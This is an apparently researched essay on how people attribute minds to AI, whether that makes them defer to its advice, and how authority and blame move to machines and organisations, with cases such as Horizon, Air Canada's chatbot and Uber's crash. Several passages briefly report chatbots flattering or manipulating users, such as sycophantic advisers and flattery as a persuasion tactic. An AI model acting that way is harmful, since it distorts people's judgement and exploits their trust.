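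Experts can mislead themselves in a similar way. In a 1976 article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous program of the 1950s, had caused needless excitement.

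We can apply his test to current terms such as "reasoning", "memory" and "attention". "Attention" does badly, since it names a way of combining vectors, which doesn't imply that the system notices anything. "Memory" does better, because a system that stores a user's nut allergy and avoids suggesting nuts a month later does part of what human memory does, whatever we call the component. The test allows mental words as long as the evidence for them would still be convincing without the label.

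Ordinary grammar may also lead people to see a mind in a machine. Freire and colleagues note that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" suggests a speaker who means it. But avoiding such verbs altogether would be awkward, and people can use them without imagining a mind, as when they say that clocks tell the time.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys about intelligence and surveys about consciousness measure different beliefs. In January 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. Of these users, 49% said the models were smarter than they were, including 26% who said a lot smarter. The survey covered only users, so it doesn't show that half of all Americans think this. Someone might also call a chatbot smarter because it knows more facts, without believing that it understands them.

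Some people who are impressed by chatbots may have a very simple picture of how they work. They can overestimate a machine's mind while underestimating its processing. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 adults what happens when a tool like ChatGPT answers a question. Of these, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. So about two-thirds described something closer to Block's lookup table or to ELIZA than to a language model.

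For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for a metaphor for AI, collecting more than 12,000 responses over 12 months. The metaphors became about 34% more human-like over the year. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to choose human-like ones. But a metaphor is not quite a belief, since someone can call AI an assistant without thinking it has a mind. Politeness isn't good evidence of belief either. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said people should say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, but most of those who are polite to chatbots said they do it because it is nice.

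On consciousness, the results depend heavily on the question:

- Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100, where 1 meant it clearly had none. About two-thirds chose something above 1. News reports often describe this as most people believing that ChatGPT is conscious, but anyone who chose 2 is included.
- Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that in 2023 about one in five American adults said that some existing AI was sentient.
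- Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5% among 838 members of the American public and 1% among 582 AI researchers.

These answers are compatible. Many people don't want to rule out machine consciousness, and far fewer believe in it.

In Colombatto and Fleming's study, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Using a chatbot may create the impression of a mind, or people who already have that impression may enjoy using it more. We can't tell which from a single survey. Knowledge of AI doesn't simply reduce such beliefs. The researchers in Dreksler's survey were more sceptical than the public about 2024, but their median estimate for 2100 was 70%, compared with 60% for the public.

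All these surveys were American and came before the models of late 2026. People elsewhere may answer differently. Freire and colleagues describe a study of reactions to robots in which animistic beliefs made East Asian participants more likely to attribute thought to the robots, and Western participants more likely to attribute emotion.

### When the impression could be right

The ELIZA effect shows that our impression of a mind is unreliable, but not that it is always wrong. If people get this impression from both ELIZA and a language model, we need other evidence to tell whether the two differ.

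Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. We therefore have to show that a language model lacks the understanding claimed for it before we can dismiss the claim as an example of the effect. Freire and colleagues similarly say that attributing a mental state to a machine need not be a mistake.

Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might just make the ELIZA effect stronger. That is a fair reply if the only evidence is that the impression lasts. But ELIZA fails as soon as a user asks about anything outside the therapy conversation, while a good model can handle follow-up questions on most subjects.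 This difference in ability would exist even if nobody felt they were talking to a person.

Weizenbaum drew a similar distinction. In 1966 he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what someone says, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed that test. The following year he described a new version that could calculate. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program checked whether a ball was a circle or a sphere before working out the answer. Weizenbaum thought nobody ever understands anyone else completely, and that we can only ask whether a listener understands well enough for some purpose. He wrote that his programs had, by this standard, "understood what they were being told".

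## Does believing a machine is intelligent make people defer to it?

ELIZA never gave advice, so its users had nothing to defer to, but today's chatbots often give it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which most messages to ChatGPT asked for information or practical guidance. People accept answers from pocket calculators, which hardly anyone considers intelligent, and ignore advice from relatives they consider very clever. Believing that a chatbot is intelligent may still make people accept its answers more readily, but we need experiments to find out how much the belief matters.

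### Measuring deference

Psychologists often measure deference with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, receives advice and then has a chance to change the answer. If the answers are numbers, the usual measure is

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose you guess that a jar holds 100 sweets, the adviser says 160, and you settle on 130. You have moved halfway towards the advice, so you score 0.5. You would score 0 if you ignored the advice and 1 if you adopted it. When a question has only two possible answers, researchers instead count how often people switch after the adviser disagrees with them.

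A high score doesn't mean that you deferred too much. If your errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to put on the advice is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of your errors and $a$ is the typical size of the adviser's. If your errors are usually twice as big, the best weight is 4/5, and your 0.5 was too low. Deference follows reliability when people give more weight to advisers who are more often right. It exceeds reliability when they would do better by giving the advice less weight. To tell these apart, researchers have to know how accurate the adviser is, and preferably vary it.

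Researchers also have to watch what people do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about how to act. The two are only loosely connected. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system were more likely to follow its recommendations, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior.

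### Abandoning algorithms and preferring them

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described "automation bias", which covers two kinds of error. People who work with an automated aid may miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. Pilots can make both errors with a cockpit warning system, though presumably none of them think it has a mind. So people can defer too much to a machine without believing it is intelligent.

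Two later findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". People in their experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

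Both findings can be true because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing errors, while Logg's generally saw none. Dietvorst's participants also often had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and many people prefer their own judgement to anyone else's. People may also be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes.

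Jones and colleagues found something like both patterns with language models. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model acting as an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to see what participants had learned about the adviser.

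When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they went along with a previously helpful model 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they never learned it, they went along with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the model's record had made no difference. Reliance began high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. This is a problem outside the laboratory, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease may never learn whether the answer was right.

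In another of these experiments, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The models and the human advisers made their own arguments, so this difference doesn't show that participants deferred to the models because of what they believed about machines. The models' arguments may have been better. They may also have been more flattering, since flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

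### Seeing intelligence and seeing feelings

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, directly studied beliefs about a machine's mind. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 mental states. Ten of these states concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and enjoyment.

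When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 0.31 percentage points for each point on the scale. Someone who rated it 30 points higher than another participant would be expected to switch in about nine more of every 100 disagreements.

People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT switched less often, by 1.04 percentage points for each point on the scale. We can't compare this number directly with the much smaller one for the other rating, because the analysis also included a term for the combination of the two ratings. Colombatto and colleagues describe the relationship with experience as weak. Ratings of consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice, and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation.

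These results count against the worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will be the most obedient. They said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they didn't follow its advice more often. That makes some sense in a quiz about populations, where a chatbot's ability to remember is more relevant than any ability to feel fear. The researchers suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

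The study was correlational and didn't change what participants believed. People who think ChatGPT is intelligent may differ from the others in many ways, including how much geography they know. But participants' deference didn't follow the advice's reliability. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants, and switching answers raised their accuracy only from 62.7% to 63.1%. Participants who happened to receive better advice were no more willing to take it.

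Another possibility is that people are drawn to AI because they don't understand it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this in seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measuring "literacy" by people's factual knowledge about AI. They also asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

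The results were the opposite. A representative sample of 1,006 Americans said whether they would rather have a person or an AI do things like invent a recipe or a funny story. For each extra question they got right on a 25-question test, their preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale. Among 234 students, willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra correct answer.

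People with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI seems magical, and this statistically explained part of the difference. In a study of 1,000 people, low scorers felt more awe at AI than high scorers did, but they also feared it more and thought it less capable. So their interest in AI didn't come from a higher opinion of its abilities. In the last study, with 1,006 participants, low scorers were keener than high scorers on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but less keen on it for other tasks.

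Tully and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, not their acceptance of what it says, so their results don't show that mystery makes people defer. Someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe because it seems magical and then decide not to follow it. The researchers also measured AI literacy instead of teaching some participants about AI and comparing them with the rest, so something else about the low scorers could explain their answers.

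### Changing the description but not the answers

To find out whether a belief causes deference, researchers have to change the belief and keep the system's answers the same. In Logg's experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But a person can expect an algorithm to estimate well without thinking it has a mind.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to testing belief in a mind. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One explained how language models work, one explained what they are useful for, and one presented them as companions with intentions. In the first study, 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models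 had each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among the others.

Nine months later the researchers repeated this with 604 new people and added eight difficult factual questions. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but it made no significant difference to how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

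| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| None | 75.8% |

The machine video, which explained the mechanism, did make people more careful about answers that contradicted themselves. Everyone agreed with these answers less often than with consistent ones, but the drop was largest among people who had watched that video. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones.

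This is the best evidence here on the question, and it suggests that modestly increasing people's belief that a machine has a mind has little or no effect on how much they defer to it, at least on factual questions with nothing at stake. A larger increase might have an effect. Each percentage in the table has a margin of error of about five points, so the study could have missed a small difference. Chen, Kim and colleagues also didn't record what participants would have answered without Theta, so some of those who agreed with it would have given the same answer anyway.

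Alternatively, the companion video may have had two effects that cancelled out. In the first study, it raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. If believing that a model is intelligent makes people take more of its advice and believing that it has feelings makes them take less, as the correlations in the ChatGPT quiz suggest, we would expect little overall change. An experiment that raised only a model's perceived intelligence would be a better test.

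Other researchers have tried to lower people's opinion of a system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with users and flatter them. A plain AI label didn't measurably change what people thought of it. Two warnings with more explicit wording made it seem less objective, and one of them also lowered ratings of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations, but they had little effect on its influence on people. Everyone used the same system, but its exact words varied because the chats were live.

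A more specific accusation seems to have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users. This lowered their ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and their intention to rely on its advice by 0.52. The drop in intended reliance is substantial, but it may not reflect what people would actually do. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights an experiment with 400 people in which warnings changed awareness more readily than behaviour. In the same experiment, measures that made the advice harder to use could reduce reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

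### Long explanations

The way an answer is written can affect how much people trust it, whatever they believe about its source. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely it was that a language model's answers were correct. The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and checked which of the two a participant had been more confident in. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations favoured the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time.

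In further experiments the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only the answer and its level of certainty. The extra confidence was misplaced, because longer explanations didn't help people recognise correct answers. They favoured the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with none, which isn't a meaningful difference.

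The wording of an explanation was more useful than its length. People thought an answer was less likely to be right when the model wrote "I am not sure", so developers could help them by making such phrases match the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that this would make people better at judging which answers were right. It didn't improve people's own answers, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the correct one. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions than the ones tested, but readers may still confuse length with accuracy.

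### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still thinking about. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

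In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Their average confidence rating was 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

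The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. The table shows how many puzzles people solved.

| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

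The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. This average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot's errors made no difference to those, the drop on the others was about 27 points, which is still large.

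With rewards and feedback, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, up from 20%. Shaw and Nave conclude that this reduced cognitive surrender. But rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, people scored about 19 points lower than they did alone if they had rewards and feedback, and about 12 points lower if they didn't. On this measure surrender didn't decrease, although the figures for working alone in that experiment come from only one puzzle per person.

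The chatbot's usual reliability may also have justified how much the participants deferred to it. It was a version of ChatGPT, which normally does well on famous puzzles, and nobody had warned them that the researchers had rigged it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when a system is more accurate than its user. The participants' mistake was not checking answers that take only a few seconds to check, for example by adding 10 cents and $1.10 to see whether the total is $1.10.

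People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This result is correlational too, and participants reported their trust after doing the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have affected it. The questions were about trust, not intelligence, so the result is even weaker evidence on whether believing a machine has a mind makes people defer to it.

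### Deferring too little

In the same experiments, people also failed to use the chatbot when it was right. In the first experiment, people with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot got 29% wrong on the puzzles where its answer was correct. Only about 4 of those 29 percentage points came from people rejecting its advice, and the rest came from puzzles on which they hadn't asked for it.

This was especially harmful when people were short of time. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Under that limit, people who used the chatbot at most once solved 34% of the puzzles. Those who used it more often solved 71% when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. People chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

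Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study rarely disagreed with the models. When they did, they were slightly less accurate than the models, answering 33% of those questions correctly compared with the models' 39%. The gap is small because the models also did poorly on these questions.

As systems improve, people lose more accuracy by rejecting their advice. Suppose you get 60% of yes-or-no questions right, an adviser gets 90% right, and your errors are independent of the adviser's. When you disagree, the adviser is right about 86% of the time. You would be right 90% of the time if you always switched to the adviser's answer, but only 77% of the time if you switched in a random 58% of disagreements, the rate in the ChatGPT quiz.

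Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent this mistake. Logg and her colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

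## How can belief in machine intelligence shift authority and blame?

Machines can gain authority through the organisations that use them as well as through what individuals believe. People in experiments on deference can ignore the chatbot, but someone whose bank refuses her a loan because of a computed score has to live with the result, whatever she thinks of the software. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006, sees a connection between individuals' beliefs and organisations' power. He thinks the idea that a machine is an intelligent being benefits whoever owns the machine.

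### A test of the judge

Lanier interprets Turing as saying that if a judge can't tell a computer from a person, we should treat them the same way. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, he objects that the person may have become more like a computer, rather than the computer more like a person. He makes the same point in *You Are Not a Gadget*, as quoted in *Where Turing Tests Go Wrong* (Jacobs, 2021). He says the test "cuts both ways", because you can't tell whether the machine is smarter or you have lowered your standards until it seems so.

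Lanier's best example is the credit rating. A program rates borrowers using a simple database, and people who want a good rating change their habits to suit it. The program then looks perceptive because the borrowers have changed. He expects this to happen most with tasks that people understand least. Anyone can see when a program gives silly advice about household bills, but a program that teaches children is harder to judge because few people know exactly how children learn. The children adapt to the program, which makes it look successful.

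He also argues that calling software intelligent does not make it more capable. A program recognises faces equally well whether its maker presents it as a tool or a mind. But users who think they are dealing with a mind are more likely to adjust to it and less likely to complain, so its designers hear less about its faults.

Jacobs offers another explanation, which is that we assume other speakers make sense. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson call this the "principle of charity", and it is close to Bender's point that we automatically imagine a mind behind any text. On this account, nobody has lowered their standards. Jacobs's and Lanier's explanations could both be true, but only Lanier's implies that years of dealing with machines make us easier to impress.

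Lanier is right that a judge's verdict can't show whether the machine or the judge has changed, but his point applies only when the evidence is somebody's impression. A proof-checking program uses the same rules each time, so lowered expectations can't explain how AI proved theorems that no human had proved.

### The people inside the machine

In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier argues that what looks like a machine's intelligence is mostly other people's work. His example is automatic translation. For three decades researchers tried and failed to find a compact algorithm that could translate using little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching phrases against a huge collection of existing human translations. Slang and current events keep changing, so the companies that run these services have to keep collecting new examples.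 Lanier says they take them from millions of translators, who don't know about it and receive nothing, while their paid work declines.

Lanier compares this to religion. In the past, people who were told to build a pyramid for a god, for example, often believed they were serving the god when in practice they were supporting its priests. Now, he says, the people who run the biggest computers can tell unpaid contributors that they are helping the AI. Presenting the system as a being that works by itself hides the contributors and makes the owners look like attendants of something greater than themselves.

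He extended the argument to language models, which he described to UnHerd in 2023 as "giant mash-ups of human creations". Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that he now compares them to Wikipedia, but with contributors who are less visible and much less willing. His remedy is "data dignity", which Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023) explains as paying people for what they contribute to the web.

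Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl made the argument political in WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*. They begin with the common claim that China will win the AI race because AI needs ever more data and Western countries insist on privacy. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to give up privacy before asking what the data are for or who will control the result. Lanier and Weyl regard "AI" more as a belief about who should run things than as a set of techniques. According to that belief, systems designed by a small technical elite should replace other people's judgement instead of assisting it.

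Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reach a similar position without the comparison to religion. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can act on it without understanding the details. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's outputs. We picture a chatbot as a character because stories have always used characters to pass on information.

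Lanier and Farrell's group are right about where models come from, but this doesn't show that models lack intelligence. A surgeon owes nearly everything she knows to other people, and we still credit her with the operation. Farrell and colleagues would reply that people also revise what they learn and form new goals, whereas large models only reorganise what people have produced. That reply was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now that models carry out long tasks as agents and are trained on whether their answers are right. Lanier's claim that models contain "no fundamental representation" also conflicts with what researchers have found inside them, such as a representation of the Othello board.

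Farrell and colleagues point out that writers and publishers need each other but want opposite things, because each gains when the other's contribution is cheap. They worry that the few companies that own the models can keep most of the benefit, which could happen whether or not the models are intelligent. They note that earlier technologies became safer through institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that people had to campaign for these.

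### How a suggestion becomes a verdict

Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, objected on moral grounds to giving machines authority. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and added that they can also flip coins. He concluded, in a passage Bender quotes, that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knows how to make a computer wise.

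This argument would be weaker if a program decided cases more fairly than human judges, who can be tired, inconsistent or prejudiced, because keeping it out of court would then harm some defendants. Weizenbaum also gave no clear test of which tasks demand wisdom. But besides an accurate decision, a defendant wants someone who has to give reasons and who can get into trouble for deciding badly, and higher accuracy doesn't provide that.

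Bender argues that automation makes it harder to trace who is responsible for a decision, though someone still is. Authority can move to a machine in four steps:

1. An organisation presents a system as knowing something, for example which applicants will repay a loan.
2. The system's output becomes the default. Staff who follow it don't have to explain themselves, and staff who overrule it do.
3. Anyone who disagrees has to prove that the system is wrong, often without seeing its data or its records of past errors.
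4. When it is wrong, the staff point to the system, the managers point to the supplier, and the supplier points to its terms of use. Nobody answers for the mistake.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained the last step in 1996, as Bender recounts. So many people help to build, buy and operate a system that no single person seems to be at fault. Software makers disclaim liability in their licences, and people accept bugs as normal. The computer is also easy to blame because it was the last link in the chain of causes.

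Lanier makes a similar observation about loans. If a bank turns down someone with a steady job, the customer hears that the algorithm, not a particular employee, made the decision. Believing that the system is intelligent could help at the first step, but the later steps depend more on rules about the burden of proof.

### The Horizon prosecutions

The worst documented case involved software that nobody called intelligent. In 1999 the British Post Office began using Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches, most of which were run by self-employed subpostmasters. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused subpostmasters of theft and fraud. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, many lost their savings, and some killed themselves.

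English law had recently made such cases easier to bring. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. From 2000 the courts instead presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

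A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the system had worked. But to rebut it, she had to find a fault that she couldn't see from her own screen. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* describes this obstacle as usually insurmountable and gives the trial of Seema Misra as an example. Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for her shortfall. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton challenged the Post Office in a civil case and went bankrupt.

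The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs a subpostmaster wouldn't notice, and it didn't tell the people it was prosecuting. Until December 2019, it maintained that the system was "robust". That month, a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that software errors could have caused the shortfalls. The courts began overturning convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest.

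It is less clear how much of this was due to the presumption. Computer Weekly says the Post Office relied on it, while Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says nobody seems to have invoked it expressly, though it still influenced the cases. The presumption can't explain why the Post Office kept quiet about the bugs. If prosecutors had disclosed them, defendants would have had the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. The harm came from both the presumption and the Post Office's control of evidence that it had reasons not to share.

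The last of the four steps is still in progress. By the end of September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in redress. Holding individuals accountable has taken longer. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that Jane MacLeod, once the Post Office's chief lawyer, faced disciplinary proceedings for not giving oral evidence to the public inquiry, not for anything she did at the Post Office. A police investigation was continuing. In October, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported that the board advising on compensation doubted whether regulators had enough power to investigate the lawyers involved.

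Reform of the presumption has been slow too. In early 2025 the government asked for evidence on a proposal to change the rule for software-generated material, including AI output, but not for things a device only records, such as text messages. The government's website still promised a summary of the responses "in due course" after a new prime minister took office in 2026. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have made computer evidence meet certain requirements before a court could admit it (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In a debate that March, Lord Beamish complained that the government had filed the problem under "too hard to deal with" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints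 at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

Horizon shows that people can be imprisoned on a machine's evidence without anyone believing that the machine thinks. Seeming mindless may even have given Horizon more authority, because an accounting program has no motive to lie, unlike a subpostmaster accused of theft. The courts already saw Horizon as a tool, which is how Lanier advises us to see computers, and they trusted it for that reason.

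### A chatbot that answers for itself

Air Canada tried to use a machine's supposed independence in the opposite way, to avoid responsibility for the machine's answers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, stated correctly on another page of the website, didn't allow claims after travel.

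Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and noted that the airline hadn't justified it. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

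The airline also said that Moffatt could have checked the other page. This argument repeats the third step, because it leaves the customer to find out whether the machine is wrong. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and few customers would have sued over so little money. But the decision shows that a tribunal can block the fourth step quite easily when the facts are plain and the customer has kept a screenshot.

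Albania's government went further than Air Canada by presenting software as an official. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use public services, would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. The stated aim was to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if choosing a contractor is purely mechanical, anyone can automate it and no minister is needed, but if it takes judgement, the elected politicians are avoiding a duty that voters gave them.

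Bender's second point is right about responsibility, but she is quick to assume that the machine would do little better than a lottery. A system that applied published criteria might well choose better than a bribed official. But someone still has to write the criteria and decide what information the system receives, and a corrupt official could do either. Giving the software a name and a title draws attention away from those people. Here, unlike in the Horizon case, treating the machine as a being helps shift responsibility.

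### The nearest human

Companies sometimes blame a person instead of the machine, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that in an automated system, the person closest to the accident may absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the organisations that designed and deployed the system. Bender's examples are pilots of highly automated aircraft, technicians who use automated medical equipment and safety drivers in self-driving cars.

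In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

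Vasquez was at fault, but her case shows that a person in a moral crumple zone can be blamed for other people's mistakes as well as her own. Her job was to watch a machine that almost always drove correctly and to react within seconds when it didn't, which people are notoriously bad at. Investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to supervise its drivers.

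Subpostmasters were in a similar position. They entered the transactions, so when the figures didn't balance, they were the obvious people to accuse. Air Canada and the Post Office both tried to protect themselves, Air Canada by distancing itself from its software and the Post Office by defending its software and blaming the people who used it.

This is a reason to be careful with the common promise to keep a "human in the loop". Suppose a benefits office employs one person to approve 400 automated decisions a day. She has just over a minute for each, her manager questions her whenever she overrules the system, and her signature is on every letter. The office can say that a human made each decision, even though she has very little power to change them.

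### Is a tool any safer than a creature?

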